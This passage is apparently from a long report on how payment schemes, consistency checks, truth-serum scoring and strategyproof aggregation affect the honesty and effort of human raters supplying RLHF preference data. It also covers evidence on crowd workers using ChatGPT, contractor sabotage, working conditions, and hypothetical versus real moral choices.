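Golden questions separated careful raters from careless ones slightly better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. With only 45 raters in each half, this difference could easily be chance. The explicit instructions were also confusing. In a task about choosing the safer answer, one told raters to pick an answer about how to hurt an ex on social media, so some raters who failed may have been following the main instructions. Every rater could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

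### Where known answers run out

Golden questions work only when a right answer exists. Suppose a company used five questions on which the public splits 60 to 40, and required raters to match the majority's answer on all five. If people's opinions on the five questions are unrelated, an honest and careful rater would pass only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A rater who always reported the majority's answer would pass every time, so a bonus for passing would encourage raters to guess public opinion instead of giving their own.

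Using a reward model to select the questions makes this mistake harder to notice. The model may assign high confidence to a comparison because everyone in an earlier rater pool agreed on it. If that pool had no devout or elderly people, raters from those groups could fail the check by answering honestly.

Another way to measure effort is to compare raters with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a paper that shares four authors with the one on golden questions, propose showing each rater some comparisons twice. They set out the argument with two formulas:

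P(rater agrees with an expert) = ½ + ½ × c × η

P(rater agrees with their own earlier answer) = ½ + ½ × (1 − δ) × η

Here η is the share of comparisons the rater judges carefully. The number c measures how clear the comparisons are and how much raters and experts agree about them, and δ measures how often a careful rater wavers.

Suppose 70% of raters would choose the same answer, and so would 70% of experts. A fully careful rater then agrees with an expert only 58% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% a guesser would get. If careful people repeat their own choices 90% of the time, self-agreement separates careful raters from guessers much better. For a rater who is careful 90% of the time, one repeated comparison then gives about 50 times as much information about effort as one expert check.

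Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of the four datasets they examined, reliably spotting a poor rater would take at least 100 to 500 expert checks. If a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week, experts would have to redo a large part of that rater's work.

The paper also compares paying a lump sum to every worker whose consistency is above a threshold with paying a small amount for each consistent repeat. The small payments bring the company closer to the result it would get if it could observe effort directly, because they reward every bit of extra care. Their shortfall from that result is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of repeats, so going from 25 repeats to 100 cuts it to a quarter. Earlier theory favoured lump sums, but it assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort.

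Two things could weaken the scheme in practice. The formula treats raters as equally likely to waver on every comparison, but in the kidney-allocation studies even careful people often changed their minds on close decisions. Repeating close decisions would make these people look lazy. The model also allows only for careful reading and random choice. A rater who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and collect every payment without reading anything.

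### Paying for agreement

Golden questions and repeats can both encourage effort, but neither gives a rater with an unpopular opinion a reason to reveal it. Some obvious ways of paying for quality give that rater a reason to hide it. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, and the company pays $1 whenever a rater matches another one picked at random. Someone who prefers B expects to earn 30 cents by admitting it and 70 cents by claiming to prefer A. If everyone in the minority reasons this way, the dataset will show unanimous support for A.

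This does little harm if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, because they are supposed to converge on one standard. But if the ratings are meant to be evidence of what people value, it destroys the information the developer was paying for.

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to solve this problem without a known right answer. These rules also compare a rater's report with other people's, but they are designed to make blind agreement worthless. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed such a rule for pairwise comparisons, the kind of data RLHF uses. Their rule combines a bonus with a penalty, and each rater has to judge only one pair.

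In a simplified example, a rater compares A with B, while other raters compare each of them with a third answer, C. If people generally like A better than B, then C should beat B more often than it beats A. A rater who reports A therefore earns $1 if one colleague chose C over B, and loses $1 if another chose C over A. If C beats B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time, a rater who reports A earns 20 cents on average. The bonus and penalty are swapped for a rater who reports B, who loses 20 cents on average. If everyone mindlessly picks whichever answer appears first, the bonuses and penalties cancel out.

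Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under their rule, meaning that no rater can gain by lying as long as the others are honest. Other equilibria exist, but among those in which everyone follows the same strategy, raters are paid the most in the honest one. The proof relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, the majority preferring A to C must be at least as large as either of the other two majorities.

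In the simplified example, though, the payment depends on what other people like. A rater who prefers B but knows that most people prefer A would earn more by reporting A. Honest reporting earns the rater more only if their own opinion is the best evidence they have of what other people think. This is often true when the chatbot answer is unfamiliar, but seldom when it concerns a well-known controversy.

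A shortcut that all raters can see may also pay better than honest reading. Suppose every rater picks the longer answer, and A is longer than B. Whenever C's length falls between the two, C beats B and loses to A, so the rater who reported A earns the full dollar. With three answers of random length, this happens a third of the time, and otherwise the rater earns nothing. The rater therefore earns 33 cents on average by comparing lengths, versus 20 cents for honest reading in the example above.

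### The Bayesian truth serum

The best-known method for rewarding honest opinions is the Bayesian truth serum, from Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer's score is

ln(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted)

Suppose 30% of raters choose B, but raters predicted 20% on average. Those who choose B then score ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and those who choose A score ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The rule rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, even if most raters chose a different one. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

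Raters have to answer before they know which answer will turn out to be surprisingly common, so it doesn't follow that everyone should now claim to prefer B. Their own opinion is a clue. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that B's support is either 30% or 10%, with equal chances. Someone who prefers B has reason to favour the higher figure, because B's supporters would be three times as common if it were true. By Bayes' rule, they should give it a 75% chance, while someone who prefers A should give it only a 44% chance. B's supporters therefore predict 25% support for B and A's supporters predict about 19%, so the average prediction is close to 20% whether the true figure is 30% or 10%.

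| Report | Score if B has 30% | Score if B has 10% | Average expected by someone who prefers B | Average expected by someone who prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.13 | −0.21 |
| A | −0.13 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.01 |

Both do better by telling the truth. B's supporters know they are probably in the minority, but they also think the minority is larger than others expect. Prelec proved that, under the method's assumptions, everyone does better by telling the truth, including people who believe their view is unusual. Unlike early forms of peer prediction, the method doesn't require the organisers to know what people believed beforehand.

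### What the truth serum takes for granted

The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs about the population, and that these beliefs diverge only because of their own opinions. *Collective Revelation* illustrates this with a question about red and white wine, as if a separate coin toss had decided each person's taste and everyone shared the same beliefs about the coins.

Real people often have very different ideas of what the public thinks. Suppose 30% of raters hold a view, but a stereotype leads people to predict 40%. Reporting the view earns ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29, and denying it earns ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.15. Raters who hold the view and know about the stereotype would score higher by lying.

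The method also stops rewarding honesty when everyone already knows how opinion divides. If people know from polls that support for B is 30%, they will predict 30%, and both answers will score ln(1) = 0. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* suggests that the method could be applied to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion, but opinion on abortion is so well publicised that honesty might earn very little. The post also describes a different use of the same idea, which is to treat the surprisingly popular option as more likely to be true. This makes sense when some people know things that others don't, but on a moral question, a surprisingly popular view may only be one that people had kept quiet about.

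*Eliciting health beliefs* (2026) raises more practical objections. The method needs a fairly large and well-mixed group of respondents, predicting other people's answers takes extra mental work, and the scoring is hard to understand. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a version for questions with two possible answers that works with as few as three people, but it still assumes that they share the same starting beliefs. A developer would also have to pay for several ratings of each pair.

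Collusion is another problem. If all the raters agree to answer A every time and to predict that everyone will answer A, their predictions are perfect and A scores ln(1) = 0. Honest raters may not do any better. When the two parts of the score count equally, the scores across the whole pool always add up to zero, so honest raters earn no more in total than colluding ones, even though they have to read the answers. In the example above, A's supporters would even gain slightly by colluding, because honest raters lose points for imperfect predictions.

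To collude deliberately, raters would need to communicate, which is easier for a team of 40 contractors with a shared chat room than for strangers on a survey site. But they might also all start choosing the safest-looking answer without discussing it, if they discover that it usually goes unpunished.

Despite these weaknesses, the method has worked in some experiments. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. People lost many points for claiming to know an invented item, and paying them according to their scores made them more truthful. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, reported more honest answers in large online surveys, on questions where they knew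 the overall distribution of honest answers. When they tried the method on a marketing question with no known honest answer, the answers changed, but they could not tell whether the answers had become more honest.

That last experiment is the closest to preference data. People can tell whether they have heard of a brand, but they may have no settled preference between two chatbot answers. The truth serum can at best get them to report an opinion they already have.

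### Raters who care about the result

The schemes so far assume that raters want money. Some raters also care what the AI system will do and may lie even without payment. A political activist might want a chatbot to favour one party, and a company's employees might want their own model to rank first.

Suppose three raters score how cautious a chatbot should be from 0 to 100. Their true opinions are 30, 40 and 60, and the developer uses the average, which is 43. The third rater wants 60 and can raise the average to 57 by reporting 100. The others may then misreport their opinions too. If the first reports 0 and the third 100, the second can report 20 and get the average of 40 they want. None of them can then do better by changing only their own report. The result is reasonable, but none of the three raters reported their true opinion.

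If the developer uses the median, or middle score, the result is 40 and no rater has a reason to lie. The third rater wants a higher result, but reporting 100 instead of 60 wouldn't change it, and reporting less than 40 could only lower it. Similarly, the first rater wants a lower result but could only raise it, by reporting more than 40. The second rater already has the result they want.

Choices between pairs limit how much one rater can exaggerate but don't prevent it. A rater who slightly prefers formal answers might honestly choose them 60% of the time, but could choose them every time to have more influence. Raters can also misreport their preferences to lower a rival answer's score. In the earlier example with answers a, b and c, b won under the Borda count although 60% of raters preferred a. If 11% of all raters, drawn from those who love a, falsely reported preferring c to b, b's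 average win rate would fall from 65% to 59.5% and a would win.

In a large pool, one dishonest rater has little influence. With 1,000 raters, one who reports 100 instead of 60 moves the average by only 0.04 points. But lying takes no more effort than answering honestly, and members of an organised group can all give the same false rating.

### What it costs to make lying useless

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied whether RLHF can remove the incentive to lie. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain from a false report, whatever the others do. They show that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences fail this test: MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help the worst-off group, and a method designed to maximise everyone's total benefit.

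Their example for the second method has two raters and two answers. To make it concrete, suppose the first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. Answer a has 0.5 points of each. Answer b has 0.75 points of accuracy and no warmth. With honest reports, a wins by 1 point to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, a appears to be worth nothing to them, so its total falls to 0.5 and b wins. The false report raises the first rater's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second rater's from 0.5 to zero.

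Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result of this method almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, the rater steers the system by pretending to have strong feelings about a feature that nobody really cares about.

Preventing such lies also has a drawback. They prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable total benefit, or 2.5% for 40 raters. The proof treats RLHF as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. In essence, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can do terribly, since that voter may disagree with everyone else and both options may be bad.

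This is a worst case, and real raters usually agree about a good deal. The theorem also allows for any combination of preferences. The median escaped it in the example about caution because everyone had one favourite point on a scale and liked results less the further they were from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same escape for a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs:

1. Fit a separate model to each rater, with a weight for every feature of an answer, such as its warmth or length.
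2. Work out how uncertain each rater's weights are, given how much data they supplied.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
4. Choose the system that does best under the least favourable medians that are consistent with the uncertainty.

The median blunts exaggeration, but errors in estimating the weights still leave a small incentive to lie. If each rater supplies n ratings and there are d features, the most that a rater can gain is proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many ratings halve it. It also depends on how well the rater's questions cover all the things the system might do. Leaving out some smaller factors, the loss of total benefit is at most proportional to

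√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, a developer needs four times as many ratings from each of them, or eight times as many in total.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The developer has to know all the relevant features in advance, and each rater's score for an answer has to be a weighted sum of them. The system must be able to vary each feature independently, for example by making its answers warmer without making them longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the raters represent the target population. If they don't, strategyproofness would make their ratings more honest but not more representative.

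The median also ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier example of the college admissions chatbot, it would leave out the Pell Grant, however much some applicants needed it, because most had no use for it. This is hard to avoid without payments. A rule that gives extra weight to people in great need also gives it to people who pretend to be in great need, because their ratings look the same.

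### Charging raters for their influence

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment removes the incentive to exaggerate by charging each person only for the loss their report causes others. Suppose one person would gain $3 from a chatty system, and two others would each gain $1 from a formal one. The developer chooses the chatty system because it creates more total benefit, and charges the first person $2, the amount the other two lose. If the chatty system were worth only $1.50 to the first person, they could still get it by claiming $3, but they would pay $2 and end up $0.50 worse off.

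Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply the idea to raters who give percentages instead of a single choice. To show why it might be needed, they use a rule that takes the lowest support any rater gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. One rater favours the first answer by 60 to 40, and all the others favour the second by 80 to 20. The lowest figures are 20% and 40%, so honest reports give a result of 33 to 67. If the first rater instead reports 87 to 13, the result becomes 60 to 40, which is that rater's true preference. This works however many other raters there are.

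Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, charging raters for the effect of their reports on others makes honest reporting their best strategy, whatever the other raters report. They suggest that a government agency could collect the charge as a tax, or that a company like OpenAI could use negative payments. Paying every contractor a generous flat fee and deducting the charge from it would be less alarming, and would give the same incentive as long as the fee doesn't depend on the contractor's answers.

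Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a more natural setting for such charges, in which several hospitals, or several departments of a company, pay for one shared AI system and tell its developer what they want. They prove that, without suitable payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. Exaggerating its dislike of its least favourite answers will usually work. They also prove that, for common training methods, essentially only one kind of payment makes honest reporting a group's best choice. Other payments that work differ from it only by amounts that don't depend on the group's own report.

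To calculate a group's charge, the developer has to know what the system would have been like without that group. This takes one extra training run per group, which is feasible for three hospitals but not for thousands of raters. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can reuse versions saved during the main training run, which requires no extra runs but weakens the guarantee. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may lead to paying some groups instead of charging them. The payment rule also doesn't work with MaxMin-RLHF, because the rule requires a goal that adds up the groups' benefits.

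The researchers tested the scheme on Llama 2 models with two invented groups, for example one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it differed from the other. With charges, honesty did best in every case they report. But each group was a reward model, and the researchers chose which lies to test. The results confirm that the calculation works on real language models, but the test didn't examine whether hospital managers would understand or trust it.

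Charges would work less well for ordinary raters than for paying customers. Many contractors don't care how the finished chatbot behaves, so they have no reason to manipulate it. A charge also wouldn't make them read more carefully, because a single rater in a large pool rarely changes the result and so would usually owe almost nothing. Measuring benefits in money gives more influence to people who can afford to pay. Even a pool that matched the population on income could produce a system that reflects the wishes of the richest raters.

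### What could work for volunteers

Most of these schemes need a wage that the company can raise or reduce, and volunteers have none. A site could give them points or a place on a scoreboard for doing well on check questions or the truth serum. This might motivate some of them, but it would also change who takes part by attracting people who enjoy competing for points. Charging volunteers would be worse, because most would leave and those who stayed would be the ones who cared most about influencing the result.

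Even without offering rewards, a site could use checks as a filter and ignore votes from people who fail golden questions or contradict themselves. This is awkward on Arena because visitors write their own prompts, so the site has no known answers to check their votes against. It would have to insert extra questions into conversations that visitors started for their own purposes.

Median rules need no payments, which makes them the most promising of the strategyproof methods for volunteers. But the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues fits a separate model to each person. According to figures Arena published in 2024, its users had cast fewer than three votes each on average, which is far too few to fit such a model. The Moral Machine collected about 14 choices per person, which is still not many for estimating someone's nine preferences. A site would also have to prevent volunteers from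 voting under multiple names, since a median protects against extreme reports but not against extra voters.

A simpler approach is to make the choice matter to the person who makes it. Picking a picture on Midjourney works this way, and so did rating answers in PRISM, where the top-rated model continued the conversation. In both cases, an honest choice gets the person a better result straight away than a careless or strategic one, so effort and honesty are rewarded without a scoring formula. However, these choices reveal what people want at that moment, which can include flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed.

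## How raters behave when little depends on honesty

According to incentive theory, people who earn the same for careless answers as for careful ones will mostly be careless. Workers can also paste a question into ChatGPT and copy back the answer. Researchers mostly had to guess how often this happened until 2026, when one group compared workers' chat histories with the studies those workers had completed.

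### What the chat histories show

For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked 2,500 workers on Prolific whether they had ever used AI on a study. In addition, 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week shared their ChatGPT histories and their lists of Prolific submissions, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Whenever a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a study, an AI model read the exchange and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

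ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1%, with no detectable rise over more than three years. The AI model's labels for the exchanges sometimes differed from those of the human coder who checked a sample. But the model can't have missed many cases, because workers sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.76% of submissions.

Twenty-one workers, or 5% of the group, made 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions, about 217 each. The other 387 averaged fewer than seven each. The published rates imply that even the 21 used ChatGPT for only about 5% of their submissions.

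Workers who used AI risked little, since the researchers running the studies approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the rest. In 60 assisted submissions, the chat included an explicit instruction not to use AI, and the workers got paid for all 60. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 5%. The researchers probably didn't notice the rule-breaking, so the payments don't show that they tolerated it.

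The workers had a free shortcut and almost no risk of losing their pay, yet they completed 99% of submissions without any visible help from ChatGPT. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the theory, but it doesn't show that the workers were careful. Someone choosing between two answers can click at random faster than they can consult a chatbot, and random clicking leaves no trace in a chat history.

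The assistance went beyond essays and quizzes. In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation, and in 53% it supplied a choice, rating or other answer of a fixed type. Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended questions, so it wouldn't catch a rater who asked ChatGPT which of two answers was better.

If raters let a chatbot make 1% of their choices, this would hardly affect a preference dataset. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, and the chatbot always picks the first. At 1%, the first answer gets 50.5% of the votes. If the chatbot makes a third of the choices, the first answer gets 67%, and the reward model learns a clear preference that people don't have.

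### Who shared their histories

These workers volunteered their records, and people who relied on ChatGPT to complete paid studies had good reason to refuse. In an earlier, unrelated study, 767 of the 2,884 people who qualified to donate their ChatGPT histories did so. Sehgal and colleagues later asked those 767 for their Prolific records, and 425 agreed. Those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is mildly reassuring. But nobody has seen the histories of the 2,117 people who never donated. If they had used AI on studies five times as often as the donors, the rate for everyone who qualified would be about 4%.

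About three quarters of the donors also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers didn't see those conversations, so the 1% estimate may be too low. It may also be too high, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with only about 63% of Prolific workers in a follow-up survey. Sehgal and colleagues say they can't tell which effect is larger.

The records also stop in February 2026 and can't show what happens when an AI agent fills in a whole survey by itself. The same paper cites an estimate that such agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

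### Why earlier estimates were so much higher

Earlier studies suggested that a third or more of online workers' answers might come from AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts, and looked for signs of AI in their keystrokes and writing. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, using a classifier trained to recognise AI-written summaries. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people across the two platforms about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted.

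| Platform and date | Task | Evidence of AI use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Summarising a medical abstract | Keystrokes and a text classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| Prolific, July 2023 | Summarising a medical abstract | A text classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | A privacy survey | Pasted text and other signs | Over 80% of people |
| Prolific, summer 2025 | A privacy survey | Pasted text and other signs | Under 10% of people |
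| Prolific, 2022 to 2026 | Any study the worker took | ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Writing a 100-word summary of a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so few tasks would tempt workers more to use one. Most studies on Prolific are probably less tempting. The platform also matters. Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on each platform and found far more signs of AI use on Mechanical Turk. That raises a concern about older preference data, because about half of Anthropic's "select" workers in 2022 came from Mechanical Turk, though they did most of that work before ChatGPT existed.

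The studies also measured AI use differently. Xu and Malkin counted a person as a user if AI had helped with even one written answer. By a similar standard, 68% of the workers who shared their histories were users, having used ChatGPT on at least one study. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so a person could use it a few times and still have used it on well below 1% of their submissions.

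Detecting AI use introduces errors of its own. If AI writes 1% of answers and a detector wrongly flags 5% of human ones, it will flag about 6% of all answers, most of them written by people. Veselovsky and colleagues adjusted one of their estimates for such errors and still got about 35%, so false alarms probably don't explain the high figure for summaries. Xu and Malkin could not know for certain who had used AI.

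Asking workers directly isn't much better. In one study that Xu and Malkin cite, 34% of participants said they had used AI. In the 2026 survey, only 11% of those asked directly admitted to ever using it on a Prolific study. Sehgal and colleagues also tried a list experiment, which hides individual answers by having participants report only how many statements in a list are true. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and the difference in average counts gave an estimate of 14% for AI use, not significantly higher than 11%. If the weekly ChatGPT users in the survey had behaved like the people who shared their histories, at least 43% of all participants should have said yes. Some may have forgotten or not counted a single quick question, but many probably didn't want to admit it. In the summarising study, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

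Asking people not to use AI can reduce how often they do. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no signs of AI use among the 50 people they asked to avoid it. Veselovsky and colleagues found a smaller effect when workers summarized abstracts. Asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing them the abstract as an image they couldn't copy, cut the estimated share of AI summaries from 28% to 16%. Workers who received the direct request also kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, even in summaries that seemed to be their own work.

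The chat histories are fairly reassuring about datasets like PRISM and HUMAINE, whose raters came from Prolific, but less informative about the contractors who rate answers for AI companies. Research surveys are often short and varied, while contractors may judge similar answers all day and have to write explanations. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid studies, which suggests that contractors could use it more often too.

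### Contractors who use AI or sabotage the work

Evidence about contractors comes mostly from journalists. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that companies supplying workers to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, who were anonymous because their employers hadn't allowed them to talk to the press. Two said that people had lost their jobs over it, and one of the contractors said it happened constantly. One admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

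Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI systems. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor wondered how much difference this made when hundreds of other people were rating too.

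One careless or malicious rater probably has very little effect on the results from a large pool. Suppose 90% of honest raters would pick the better of two answers. If one rater in 100 clicks at random, the share picking the better answer falls to 89.6%. If that rater always picks the worse answer instead, it falls to 89.1%. In a team of 40 who do equal amounts of work, one such saboteur would lower it to 87.8%. Check questions with known answers should expose a persistent saboteur even faster than someone who guesses, because the saboteur gets nearly all of them wrong.

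Four interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. Contractors with a grievance or a good story are more likely to talk to a reporter, and someone who says people get caught "all the time" in a workforce of thousands could mean 1% of them or 20%. The number of dismissals is also a poor measure, because it depends on how hard the company looks.

The internal documents Cox obtained are stronger evidence. One of them forbids the contractors who review other people's work from using AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and warns them not to reveal what made them suspicious. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. A company wouldn't have such rules unless it thought the problem was real. But the first two signs appear only in written text. If a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes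 and then selects that answer, reviewers have almost no way to tell.

Contractors face a penalty, unlike the Prolific workers who were paid for all 60 submissions that broke the rules. Whether the penalty deters them depends on their chance of getting caught, which nobody has published.

### Pay, time limits and pressure to agree

Even raters who want to do a good job may not get the chance. In 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives their median pay as $15 an hour. About a quarter spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of workers were paid for waiting. At $15 an hour, someone who works the median 29 paid hours a week and waits another eight unpaid earns about $11.75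 an hour overall.

More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been trained enough to do. The workers also complained of unclear evaluation metrics, so some raters may not know what standard their work has to meet.

Both publishers campaign for better conditions for these workers, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to respond. The 160 respondents also did many kinds of data work, not only rating AI answers. The percentages therefore shouldn't be generalized to the whole industry.

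Reporting from a newspaper without that interest supports some of the same complaints. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025) draws on interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies Google with raters. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for more specialised ones. One rater at first had 30 minutes per task to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each, and later had only 15. If a task had two such answers, reading them once would take around four minutes, leaving 11 to check every factual claim in both and decide which was better.

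Managers had first told another worker to put quality before speed. She said a supervisor later told her to "just get the numbers done". Google had also stopped letting contractors skip questions outside their expertise, according to a TechCrunch report that Bansal cites. Contractors instead had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One rater with no knowledge of astrophysics had to check the accuracy of an answer about it.

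When two GlobalLogic raters gave different ratings, they met to reach a consensus. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. Such social pressure can hide real differences of opinion, just as paying raters to match each other can.

Google said that the ratings are one of many data points it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its algorithms or models. GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google is right, bad ratings from these workers would affect its measurements of its systems more than they would affect how the systems work.

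Neither the union nor the Guardian measured whether time pressure made ratings less accurate. A company could find out cheaply by randomly assigning raters 15 or 30 minutes for the same tasks and comparing their answers with an expert's.

### Imagined choices and real ones

A rater can be careful and sincere and still misjudge what they would want if something depended on the choice. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. It is one reason economists usually insist on real payoffs in experiments. Moral psychologists have mostly relied on imagined cases, because they can't harm real people to test a theory.

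Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, made such a choice seem real. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Bostyn and colleagues replaced the people with mice. In a laboratory, 192 students each saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the one. The machine never delivered shocks. Another 83 students only read a description of this situation and said what they would do.

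In the imagined version, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% didn't press it in the laboratory. In Bradley–Terry terms, the score gap in favour of pressing is 0.66 for the imagined choices and 1.66 for the laboratory ones. Most people in both groups chose to press, but a value model fitted to the imagined choices would greatly understate how strongly people lean towards acting.

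*What we say and what we do*, an earlier study by FeldmanHall and others, found that people were more willing to harm others for money in reality than in an imagined version of the same situation, as Bostyn and colleagues summarise it. The motive was greed in that study and reducing total harm in Bostyn's, but in both, people seemed more reluctant to hurt anyone when they were only imagining it.

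The mouse experiment changed the setting as well as the stakes. Students in the laboratory saw live animals and a countdown, while the others read a paragraph. The setting can matter even when every choice is imaginary. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) found that the effect of the decision-maker's role on people's judgements reversed when the dilemma was moved to a more familiar context. Students in the mouse experiment may also have suspected a trick. Asked afterwards how sure they had been that there would be no shocks, they answered 55% on average. But only 12 said they had been completely certain, and leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results.

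A simpler explanation of the 18-point difference is that people became more willing to act, while their moral reasoning stayed the same. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) argues for this kind of response bias. Which explanation is correct matters for theories of moral judgement, but less for anyone using the data, since the recorded choices differ either way.

### Do imagined choices predict real ones?

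Bostyn and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that imagined dilemmas don't predict what a person will do in a real one. All the students had rated, on a five-point scale, how much they approved of sacrificing one to save many in ten traditional dilemmas. Each extra point of approval roughly doubled the odds of pressing the imaginary button (an odds ratio of 2.14). For the real button, the ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant.

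This claim drew four published commentaries. In one, Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it wasn't significant. Two of the original researchers, Bostyn and Roets, accepted this point in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019). They said their study had been far too small for this test and that further statistical analysis didn't settle the question. Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings differently and found a borderline link between imagined and real choices. Bostyn and Roets called this measure flawed but acknowledged that there might be a small effect.

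Later research suggests that answers to hypothetical dilemmas are connected to real behavior. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with 794 participants, with people in place of the mice and, this time, real shocks. Participants could let two volunteers, who were working with the researchers, receive a painful electric shock, or have a third receive it instead. Answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted what people did, according to the paper's abstract. In a popular article, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn called the connection "only very modest".

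When participants faced the same decision again, about a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second. That is possible even though two thirds repeated their choice, if one option was much more popular. For example, if 79% of people chose it each time, two unrelated decisions would match about two thirds of the time.

The test whose participants most resemble an online rater pool comes from economics. For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), Dickinson recruited 301 Prolific workers who had answered imagined trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. This time, each bag of money on the tracks stood for another participant's $1 bonus. Workers decided what to do in 15 scenarios, such as whether to divert the trolley from five bags to one. Dickinson then picked one scenario at random to count, and some participants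 really lost their bonus.

Even after so long, the old answers about imaginary deaths still predicted these choices to a statistically significant degree, which suggests that hypothetical questions measure something lasting about a person. But personality traits such as sadism and narcissism, which had predicted people's choices in the earlier data, didn't predict them in the same way once money was at stake.

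Dickinson's study can't show whether real consequences change the average answer, because losing a dollar isn't comparable to dying. The person deciding also kept their own bonus whatever they chose, though their choice could cost other people money. That is close to the position of someone rating a chatbot for strangers.

### How much of this applies to AI answers

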